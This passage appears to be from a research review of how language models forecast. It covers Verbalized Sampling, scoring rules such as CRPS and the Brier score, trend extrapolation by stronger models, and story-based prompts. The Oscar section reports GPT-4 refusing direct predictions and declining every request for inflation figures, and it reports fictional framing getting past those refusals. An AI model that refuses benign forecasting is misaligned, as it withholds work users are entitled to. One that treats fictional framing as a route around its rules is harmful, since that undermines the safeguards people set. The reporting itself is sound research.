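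As with OLMo-2, part of the collapse comes before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, differed in meaning at each stage of its training. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, the base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the variety, and typicality bias in the preference data can explain only the second halving.

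### One answer, a list or a distribution

In Verbalized Sampling, the user prompts the model to write five possible responses to each query, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In one variant, the user asks instead for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. In another, the model reasons before it answers, and in a third, the user keeps asking for five more responses in the same conversation. Five is a compromise, because the responses get worse when the model has to write too many at once.

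Verbalized Sampling can help even if training has narrowed the model's answers to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain why with an extreme case, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If asked for one joke about coffee, it tells the same joke every time. If asked for five different jokes, it writes the same list every time, but a user who picks from the list at random gets each joke a fifth of the time. If asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives the user probabilities to pick by. The single reply can then represent any distribution over the five jokes, including the one that the base model learned.

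The proof of this last step shows only that such a reply is possible, not that a real model will give it. It sets the stated probabilities equal to the base model's and confirms that picking by them reproduces the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues expect some error in practice, and prove that errors in the stated probabilities lead to errors of at most the same size in the draws.

The proof that a list gives each answer an equal chance also depends on the entries all being different. If the model may repeat entries, it can express a 70/30 split without stating probabilities by listing seven A's and three B's. GPT-4o wrote such lists accurately.

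### What the method changed

Verbalized Sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time when Zhang and colleagues had models continue poems, write stories and tell jokes. They collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. To measure variety, a program turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the responses were. In one example, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a flat tyre and a fork in the road with the ordinary prompt, but five different jokes with Verbalized Sampling.

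Verbalized Sampling added more variety in stronger models, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much as the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The longer instructions lowered writing quality somewhat, but less so in the larger models, where the versions with reasoning or several turns improved it. This comparison covers only two pairs of models, and another language model judged the quality.

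In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers in one reply and a probability for each. Most of the experiments also tested asking for the list without probabilities, which helps separate the effects of the two requests.

| Measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
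| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of jokes, same scale | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of correct answers found in 100 responses | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

The fourth row comes from 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". Asking for one answer at a time produced a tenth of the correct answers, asking for a plain list produced nearly two thirds, and asking for probabilities as well produced slightly more. The results for the die show the same pattern. Asking for a list accounted for about 95% of the improvement on these two tasks, but for poems and stories, people noticed little difference until the prompt also asked for probabilities.

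Asking for probabilities also helped when the models were used to generate training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 maths problems under each prompt, and the researchers trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 30.6% on three maths tests when the problems had been written one at a time, 34.3% when they came from lists without probabilities, and 36.1% when they came from lists with probabilities.

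The simulated donations are closer to forecasting because they can be compared with a real outcome. In each conversation of an earlier experiment, one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations, then compared the simulated donations with the real ones. One measure was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.39 means that, at some donation amount, the share of simulated people who gave that much or less differed from the real share by 39 percentage points.

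| How the model chose each reply | Largest gap | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Plain list | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| List with probabilities, random pick | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| List with probabilities, pick weighted by them | 0.246 | 0.628 |

Verbalized Sampling produced a more realistic mix of generous and reluctant people, but it hardly improved the prediction of what any particular person would give. Asking about one tram line is like predicting one person, because the asker needs the right odds for her line rather than a realistic mix of lines.

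Using the stated probabilities to choose a reply also gave a worse match than ignoring them and picking at random. But the model always wrote five candidates in the weighted version and chose how many to write in the random one, so the comparison doesn't prove that the probabilities did harm. It also gives no sign that they helped.

### A plain request for everything

Liu, Xu and colleagues (April 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a simpler prompt that asks the model to list all the answers it can think of. In an appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, they report that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the simpler prompt or worse on GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They therefore left it out of their main experiments, which were about how to choose the best of 18 models for each question.

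A program scores each set of answers by its coverage. It removes duplicates, adds up the quality of the remaining answers and divides by the highest possible total. For simple questions, such as naming the countries of North America, coverage is the share of correct answers found. For open-ended requests, such as asking for a joke, a reward model grades each answer's quality.

They tried each request in two formats. One put it in the user's question. The other put it in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question, and used Zhang and colleagues' wording, changed to ask for all possible responses instead of five. The table shows coverage after 50 answers.

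| Model and questions | In the question: plain | In the question: with probabilities | System prompt: plain | System prompt: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 8B, simple | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

The plain request in the user's question gave higher coverage than the original Verbalized Sampling format in all four rows. Most of that difference came from the system prompt, which lowered coverage with or without probabilities. With the system prompt, adding probabilities made little difference for GPT-4o and helped Llama on simple questions. When the request was in the user's question, adding them lowered coverage in three of the four rows.

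So the comparison is evidence against the claim that variety depends on asking for probabilities, but it isn't conclusive. Neither model is recent, and Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in stronger models. The grading of open-ended answers may also penalise unusual ones. Liu and colleagues graded them with a reward model from Skywork, and Zhang and colleagues had found typicality bias in Skywork's preference data. The grading objection doesn't apply to the simple questions, which have fixed correct answers, and GPT-4o still did better on those without probabilities.

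Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse further down the list. On one set of open-ended questions, answers from "list everything" prompts were on average about a third as long as those from prompts for a single answer. Someone who asks for twenty futures of the tram line should expect the last few to be thin, and may do better to ask for a list first and details afterwards.

A plain list is enough if she only wants to learn about outcomes she hadn't considered. But to decide whether to rent the shop, she needs accurate probabilities.

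### What the probabilities count

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities for US states matched how often the states appear in text like its training data. They counted each state's name in RedPajama, a large public collection of such text, then asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 states and averaged its answers over ten trials. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.12, about the same as between a 74/26 split and an even one, so the match was good but not perfect. When asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming California and Texas.

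This result is a success by the method's own standard, which is to recover what the base model learned. But no event in the world would make "Ohio" a correct answer to "Name a US state" 3% of the time. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, makes the same point about this test and similar ones with countries and programming languages, which used how often each answer occurs as their standard rather than the probability that an event holds. The test on 40 questions with many answers also used frequencies in RedPajama as its standard, and it counted the model's answers without looking at the stated probabilities.

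How often text predicts an event can differ widely from how often the event happens. Take a volcano near a large city that erupts about one year in fifty. Reporters write more about eruptions than about quiet years, so suppose that of 1,000 passages about what the volcano will do next year, 300 describe an eruption. A model that matched the frequencies in the text perfectly would put 30% on an eruption, fifteen times the actual frequency. Its average Brier score would be (0.30 − 0.02)² + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.098, five times as bad as the 0.0196 of a forecaster who says 2% every year.

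People write about events because they are frightening, new or politically useful, not only because they are likely. For the tram, a fight over cancelling the project may fill the local paper for months, while a six-month delay caused by a missing cable gets one paragraph. A distribution that follows the text would then give too much weight to cancellation and too little to dull delays. Getting closer to the base model wouldn't correct this, and might make it worse.

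A model may also have learned the volcano's record, and which number it gives may depend on how the prompt is worded. The Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for the probability of each response, which could mean how likely the model is to write that response or how likely the described event is. The second meaning makes no sense for a poem but is the one a forecast needs, so a forecasting prompt should ask explicitly for the probability that the outcome will happen, though this doesn't guarantee a better number.

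The answers may also fail to form a partition. Suppose a model gives these five replies about the tram:

| Response | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| It opens in October 2028, as planned | 0.35 |
| It opens in December 2028 with borrowed trams | 0.10 |
| It opens in spring 2029, after a failed test run | 0.25 |
| It opens in autumn 2029, after a dispute with the contractor | 0.15 |
| The new council cancels it | 0.05 |

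The first two responses both describe an opening by the end of 2028, so the stated chance of that is 45%, not 35%. The next two add up to 40% for 2029. The total is only 90%, so the remaining 10% has to cover an opening in 2030 or later and everything else the model left out. The variant that samples from the tails is even less suitable as a forecast. Five responses below 10% each add up to less than 50%, so most of the probability lies outside the list. This variant can still help find neglected possibilities.

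### Scores on real questions

To test whether Verbalized Sampling improves forecasts, researchers could ask a model a few hundred forecasting questions, once asking for a single probability and once using Verbalized Sampling, and compare the Brier scores after the outcomes are known. No such test seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from questions whose answers people already know, and it is mixed. According to Jhang's summary, GPT-4 was better calibrated on two quiz datasets when it gave four candidate answers with probabilities instead of one, but worse calibrated on a third. In other research, stating a full distribution over the candidate answers improved the Brier score on several datasets but worsened it for a small model on olympiad mathematics.

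Jhang's own experiment tests how models revise their probability estimates when given new information. A model reads a short description, estimates how likely a statement about it is, then reads one more sentence and estimates again. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain until one learns that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. The experiment covered 15 set-ups, some with current commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model gave a single probability in one version, and in the other it gave five possible values for that probability, each with a weight, from which a program calculated a weighted average.

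The weighted version reduced the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also usually made the models less responsive to the new sentence. The change in average movement in the right direction ranged from a 13.7-point drop to a half-point gain. Taking the value with the largest weight, instead of the average, kept more of the movement in 14 of the 15 set-ups.

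Averaging several estimates pulls a forecast away from the extremes. That would improve the score of an overconfident forecaster like Dan and worsen the score of an overly cautious one like Cleo. Jhang's statements have an agreed direction of change but no correct probability, so the experiment can't show whether the models are overconfident or too cautious.

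## Forecasts of epidemics and prices: stronger models follow the trend too far

Researchers can check forecasts of case counts and prices, unlike Jhang's statements, by showing a model the first part of a series and comparing its forecast with the rest. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests 29 language models this way. On series that grew faster and faster and then turned, the more capable models made worse forecasts. But when the researchers converted some of the same answers into yes/no forecasts, the more capable models did better. The results differ because the two scores treat very high numbers differently.

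### Five values and what each one costs

Suppose a disease is spreading through a city, and the health office wants to know how many new cases there will be in a week three months from now. A quantile forecast gives a few values that the count should fall below with given probabilities. Merrill and colleagues asked for five, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Here are two such forecasts, which differ only in the last value, with the penalty for each value if the count turns out to be 500.

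| Chance of a lower count | First forecast | Cost | Second forecast | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 200 | 30 |
| 25% | 350 | 37.5 | 350 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 600 | 50 | 600 | 50 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 125 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 150 | 20,000 | 1,950 |

The cost is the pinball loss. For a value q at level τ and an outcome y, it is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the value, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

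So the 90% value of 2,000 costs 0.1 × 1,500 = 150, and the value of 20,000 costs 0.1 × 19,500 = 1,950.

At the 90% level, the loss penalizes a forecast nine times as heavily for each case it falls short by as for each case it overshoots by. That suits planners who fear being underprepared, and *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses losses at high levels for this reason. If the count had been 5,000, the loss would have been 2,700 for the first forecast's 90% value and 1,500 for the second's. The second forecast's higher value has the lower loss whenever the count exceeds 3,800.

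With these weights, a forecaster also gets its best expected score by reporting its honest estimates. Raising the 90% value by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty when the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 when it is higher. On average, these changes balance when the outcome falls below the value nine times out of ten, which is what a 90% value means.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average pinball loss over all levels. With only five levels, doubling the average of the five losses approximates it, giving 157 for the first forecast and 877 for the second. *SPECTRA* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, uses the same approximation with its own set of levels. Merrill and colleagues instead drew straight lines between the five values and scored the resulting curve. If a forecaster gives a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that number and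 the outcome, as *exdqlm* (2026), a paper on a statistics package, points out.

With linear interpolation between 350 and 600 cases, both forecasts give a 70% chance of more than 400 cases, which does happen, so each gets a Brier score of 0.09. The second forecast also gives about a 22% chance of more than 5,000 cases, which doesn't happen, but its Brier score on that question is only 0.05. No single yes/no question gives it a terrible score. The CRPS adds up these small penalties across every threshold, to 20,000 and beyond, and has no upper limit.

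### Where the ranking turned over

Merrill and colleagues measured the capability of models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests. For each set of series, they ranked the models by the index and by average CRPS, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if a more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

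| Series | What the models saw | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy games | a report on turn 60 | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Strategy games | the same | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | 60 days of rising cases | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a crash | 60 days of growth | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19, 60 countries | 60 days | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
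| House prices, 19 US cities | 60 months, to December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | monthly figures | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 seasons in US states | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, the same seasons | 12 weeks | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

The 95% interval for the correlation is −0.72 to −0.02 for the long game forecasts and −0.70 to −0.03 for measles at 16 weeks, so either true correlation could be close to zero. Among OpenAI's ten models, the correlation for the long game forecasts was −0.80, counting only quantities that can shrink, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain that result. The measles result is more fragile, because without the three Mistral models the correlation weakens to −0.20, which chance could easily produce.

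The games come from ForecastBench-Sim, a set of forecasting questions about Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had computer players play the games, paused each one at turn 60 and gave the models a report of about 300 lines on its history. The models then forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. No model could have read the answers during training, and the researchers didn't have to wait years for them. The models made almost no errors on questions about facts already in the report, so misreading it didn't cause their forecasting errors.

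A civilisation can lose money, land, people and cities, and in 91% of the games a treasury fell more than 40% from its peak. Technologies can only accumulate, and the overall score is protected from long declines. At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that can collapse and positive for the other two. However, only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own, and the six results aren't independent because they come from the same games.

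The long-range game forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. Among nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the average Brier score on yes/no questions at 210 turns was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. At that range, the correlations compare models with almost no forecasting skill, which may differ mainly in how extreme their probabilities are.

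### Growth that has to stop

To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N and recoveries = γ × I.

Infections grow by a roughly constant percentage while nearly everyone is susceptible. Later, fewer susceptible people remain. In each simulation, a public health measure also cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149. The models received only the rise, as an unlabeled list of numbers.

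Suppose the list ends at 100 new infections a day, growing 10% daily. Extending that growth for 210 days gives 49 billion new infections a day, six times the population of the world. If the series had been growing by ten infections a day instead, the forecast would be 2,200. Misjudging how long a trend lasts therefore causes a much larger error when growth is exponential than when it is linear.

The linear series tested this. They had the same kind of sudden drop, but more capable models forecast them better. In another version the drop was permanent, and the correlation was still positive, at +0.70. A crash alone therefore doesn't reverse the ranking. (The paper is inconsistent about the first linear test. It also gives +0.52, and one passage describes the correlation as null, though no version is negative.)

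Merrill and colleagues didn't test growth that keeps accelerating throughout the forecast period. They argue that it should cause no reversal, but testing it would have been a useful check, because models that extend the curve might have scored very well. Three of the four real datasets have the same gap, because the researchers chose the COVID-19 series, the house prices and the hyperinflations for their broken trends. A forecaster who always expects a turn will score well on such data, so these tests can't show how often following the trend is a mistake in ordinary use.

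The measles data are better in this respect because they cover every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, regardless of severity. But each wave of infection still rises and falls within the season.

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent regional series and +0.22 on explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, though the latter test used only seven models. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that the trigger was accelerating growth that risked a turn, and they attribute the influenza result to that disease's milder growth. Even in the most explosive flu epidemics, the median overshoot was threefold.

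### Too low most of the time, and sometimes absurdly high

Reporting the loss separately for each level, as *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) also does, shows where forecasts differ. For game quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90% level fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation at the 10% level stayed nearly flat. According to Merrill and colleagues, the more capable models raised their upper values to follow the growth but left their lower values unchanged.

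The upper values were still too low more often than they should have been. In the games at 210 turns, outcomes fell below the 90% value only 61% of the time, and for measles at 16 weeks, only 21% of the time. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% on both, but their overshoots were large enough to ruin their average scores.

For measles, the three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while o4-mini's was above 100,000. A single forecast with a score of 134 million would raise the average over 1,339 seasons to 100,000, even if the other 1,338 were perfect. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to routine seasons, in which the count stays near the middle of the forecast and the 90% value is far above it. That explanation fits the measles data poorly, because 90% of the outcomes were above the models' median forecasts.

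A yes/no score limits how much any one absurd number can affect the result. When Merrill and colleagues converted the five values for the games into the probability of exceeding a typical outcome, the correlation changed from −0.51 under CRPS to +0.50 under the Brier score. Most published tests of forecasting models use yes/no questions, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on them. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring whole distributions, or at least asking about high thresholds. Their measles data suggest that the thresholds would have to be very high, because the Brier score still favoured the more capable models at a threshold that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded.

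At 180 to 210 turns, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% values. Across the four quantities that can collapse, outcomes at 210 turns fell below the 10% values as often for stronger models as for weaker ones. For a user who wants alternative futures, this may be a more basic failure than the errors in the upper values, because the range left out a collapse that was about as likely as not.

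### Size and post-training in one family

The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They tested two sizes (70 billion and 405 billion parameters), each as a base model and after post-training. Each version continued the same 100 synthetic epidemics and 100 linear series ten times, and the ten continuations of each series together formed the forecast. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the best and worst tenth of the series.

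| | 70B base | 70B post-trained | 405B base | 405B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, trimmed mean | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 36 quadrillion |
| Epidemics, median | 190 | 230 | 680 | 23,000 |
| Linear series, trimmed mean | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the median score, but it made the score at least ten times worse on 41 of the 100 epidemics, compared with 63 in the larger model. No score worsened that much at 16 days ahead, because the curves hadn't yet had time to separate.

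As in Jang and colleagues' experiment with the α factor, moving from base model to assistant made the draws worse. Post-trained models often give nearly the same answer each time, so perhaps fewer of the ten continuations included a turn in the trend, though the comparison doesn't test this. It also can't isolate which part of post-training is responsible, because Meta's process combines instruction tuning, preference training and safety training. The models continued a list of numbers because base models don't reliably follow a requested format, and the difference between base model and assistant might not appear if they stated five quantiles instead.

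### The currency reform that didn't count

Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a series of Brazilian consumer prices from 1985 to 1989 and a brief note on what kind of data it was. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, which added uncertainty on the low side. It then wrote "But following the trend..." and gave a median forecast that was about seven million times too high.

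This answer named the right alternative, but none of its forecast values allowed for it. Suppose a price index stands at 1,000 and will reach a billion in four years if inflation continues, or 10,000 if a reform succeeds. A forecaster who gives the reform a 30% chance should put her 10% and 25% values near 10,000 and the other three near a billion. If she gives it a 60% chance, the median should be near 10,000 too. But if she takes the trend and adds a margin on each side, all five values will be near a billion, whatever she wrote about reform.

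Ignorance of the history doesn't seem to be the cause. When asked what was happening in each country's economy during the period, four models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses concerned Indonesia in 1993–97, where the currency collapsed only at the end of the period. However, the forecast depended on when the hyperinflation ended, which is harder to know than whether it happened.

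### Warnings and labels

When Merrill and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the current trend may or may not continue, the reversal remained for COVID-19 (correlation −0.60) and hyperinflation (−0.50). For house prices, the correlation shrank to −0.26, which is no longer reliably different from zero.

Naming the data had a larger but less consistent effect. With the country and start date in the prompt, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices it rose by 0.86, to just above zero, and for hyperinflation it didn't change. The COVID-19 improvement may partly be memory, because the country and date identify a wave whose outcome may have been in the model's training data. A test on measles was fairer because the researchers described the data only as figures for a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year. The correlation rose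 from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks.

All these figures describe how the models rank against each other, not how good their forecasts are. A warning that helped every model equally would leave the correlation unchanged. Someone choosing a prompt for one model needs to compare that model's scores with and without the warning.

Most of the tests outside the games also ran with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, but more reasoning doesn't seem to remove the problem. In the games, where models ran with their default settings, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned, compared with −0.42 for all 28 in that test. The researchers also reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. GPT-5.1's scores improved at 8 and 12 weeks, but all three models' scores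 changed little at 16 and 20 weeks.

Merrill and colleagues posted their results in May 2026, and stronger models have been released since. As of early December, nobody seems to have rerun the study on the autumn 2026 models or published a reply. Without a rerun, there is too little evidence to assume that the study's trend continues in newer models.

By contrast, programs built specifically for time series extended trends less than classical statistical methods did in a comparison on 36 series (*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, 2026). This helped when the trend was weak, but when it was strong the programs were only competitive with the classical methods. They aren't a general replacement for language models, though. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of series affected by known interventions, leading language models were more accurate than the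 specialised programs.

### How often the outcome falls inside the range

Most quantities in the news change less sharply than case counts in an epidemic or prices in a hyperinflation. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about such quantities, for example how large the year's silver shortage would be. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers came from articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. Each model gave a range that should contain the answer with 90% probability.

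None of the models came close to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. The models did worse on larger numbers. Most managed over 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% for answers above 100,000, where several fell below half. The true shortfall may be larger, because some questions needed no forecast. One published example asks about the climate finance that rich countries had promised for 2035, which governments agreed in November 2024.

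Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, which seems to contradict Merrill and colleagues. On frequency, however, the two studies agree, since Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models' 90% values came closer to holding 90% of outcomes. The difference lies in how much a huge miss costs. Counting hits treats a range that misses by a little the same as one that misses by a factor of a million. Qin and Andriushchenko also use a score that takes width and distance into account, but they apply it to logarithms. For a 90% range from l to u, it is

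ln(u) − ln(l) + 20 × (the distance on the log scale by which the outcome misses the range).

If the outcome is 800, a range of 100 to 400 scores 15.2, with ln 4 = 1.4 for its width and 20 × ln 2 = 13.9 for the miss. A range of 50 to 1,600 contains the outcome and scores 3.5. Raising the top of a range from 2,000 to 20,000 adds ln 10 = 2.3 to this score, whereas it added 1,800 to the pinball loss in the example with 500 cases. A hospital that pays for every empty bed should care about the difference in cases, but someone who only needs to know whether to expect hundreds or thousands may prefer the log score. Rescoring the measles and epidemic forecasts on a log scale would show how much of the reversal depends on a few very large values.

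GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer 75% of the time when Qin and Andriushchenko stated a confidence level in the prompt, and 68% when they didn't. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 74% and 67%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at a medium reasoning setting. When the researchers asked for 95% confidence instead of 90%, the models widened their ranges too little, so the ranges fell further short of the requested rate.

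## Story, scenario and base-rate prompts tested on real questions

Other researchers have changed how the model reaches its forecast, rather than just adding a sentence to warn it that the trend may not continue. They had it write a scene set after the event, imagine why a prediction failed, or start from how often similar things have happened. The benefits have mostly been too small to distinguish from chance, and a few prompts made the forecasts clearly worse.

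### Oscar night, written in advance

*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports evidence for story prompts from an experiment in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT's training data then ended in September 2021, so the experiment used questions about events of 2022. For five Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

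| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *Coda* | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gap comes from refusals. Asked directly about the best actor, GPT-4 made no prediction in almost half of its answers and gave several names in another 26%. When it named only one man, it chose Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times, so 73% of its single picks were right. The refusals disappeared in the stories, where a presenter opens an envelope and has to read out a name. Pham and Cunningham suspect that fiction gets around OpenAI's rules against risky predictions. Refusals don't explain the whole gap, though. For best actress, GPT-4 chose Chastain in about 22% of the direct answers that gave one name, compared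 with 42% of all the stories.

Asking for a story could also make the answers more uniform without making them correct. The older ChatGPT-3.5 wrongly named J. K. Simmons as the winner of the supporting actor award in 21% of its direct answers and 83% of its stories.

GPT-4's choice of Kotsur 100 times out of 100 is suspicious for another reason. In September 2021, the awards that usually predict the Oscar winners had not yet been given out, so no forecaster could have been certain. GPT-4 may have repeated its most likely answer, as GPT-4o did with the 70/30 target, or some results may have leaked into its training data.

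Pham and Cunningham took this risk seriously. Their assistants didn't use web browsing, and they finished the Oscar questions before OpenAI offered it to subscribers. In May 2024 they repeated the experiment with versions whose training data covered 2022, and accuracy rose, often to 100%. They conclude that the 2023 answers were real predictions. The rerun shows that the earlier GPT-4 hadn't learned all the results from its training data, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 had learned some. The best evidence against a large leak is GPT-4's failure on *Coda*, because a model trained on coverage of the ceremony should have identified the winning film. Even without a leak, five prizes from a single evening are weak support for a general claim about stories.

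The same paper asked both models for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, and they refused every direct request. In the stories, the figures depended on who was speaking. When an economics professor lectured to students, the spread of GPT-4's inflation figures included the official rate in only four months. When Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, gave the speech, the spread covered more of the comparison figures, but it was wide from the start. For October 2021, a month after the training data ended, the middle 90% of GPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. Because the spread changed with the speaker, it is a poor guide to how uncertain inflation was.

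Pham and Cunningham then added Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine to the Powell prompt. GPT-4's inflation predictions, already too low, fell further, and its unemployment predictions got worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary forecasting prompts. Recent news improved predictions on some questions but worsened them on others, where the models relied on rumours or gave the latest reports too much weight.

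### The same news, with and without a script

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tried a story prompt on a much wider range of events. The main test used 334 yes/no questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and September 2024. Twelve models received the same summaries of news articles under both prompts. Each model answered every question five times, and Lu calculated the Brier score of the median answer. These are six of the twelve models.

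| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story, and Qwen3-235B did slightly better. DeepSeek-V3's stories scored worse than answering 50% to every question would have. On another 130 questions from the following months, ten of the twelve did worse with the story, though o3's loss shrank to 0.017.

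The two prompts differ in much more than the story. The direct prompt, which fills most of a page, tells the model to start from base rates, weigh arguments on both sides, give a range and then settle on a number. The story prompt asks for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the event would have happened. In the script, the election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, say what probability their models had given. The prompt states that these models are never wrong, because without that line the characters sometimes expressed regret that a forecast had failed and then moved on.

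Lu concludes that fictional framing lowers accuracy. But the script prompt also dropped the advice on base rates and left little room for analysis, which could also explain the results. A cleaner test would keep the requested analysis the same in both prompts and change only whether the model presents its answer as a report or a scene.

Pre-training still gives us a good reason to distrust the fiction itself. When a base model was trained, every available text set in a later year was a story, a plan or a guess. A model that continues such text well will produce what writers tend to imagine, which isn't necessarily what is likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) tentatively suggests that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as made up, but offers this only as an anecdote from attempts to make the model write an authentic text from a later date.

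### An answer that has to fit its beginning

A story also needs a definite outcome. In the Oscar scene, once an aunt on the sofa has said that this is surely Kotsur's year, the presenter is more likely to read out his name. In Lu's script, the characters start with whether the event took place, and the probability has to be above 50% for a "yes" and below 50% for a "no".

Suppose the model's information supports a 40% chance that the tram line opens on time. In 40% of its scripts, the line has opened on time and the characters report that they had forecast 90%. In the rest it hasn't, and they report that they had forecast 10%. A single script then has an expected Brier score of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.24 expected from stating 40%. The average over many scripts would be 42%, which is nearly right, but few people ask for many scripts.

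Lu's results only partly support this explanation. Taking the mean of the five scripts instead of the median improved the score for ten of the twelve models, including GPT-4.1, whose score improved from 0.184 to 0.173. But the two Claude Sonnet models were underconfident. In their scripts, they gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, so committing early to "yes" or "no" can't be their main problem.

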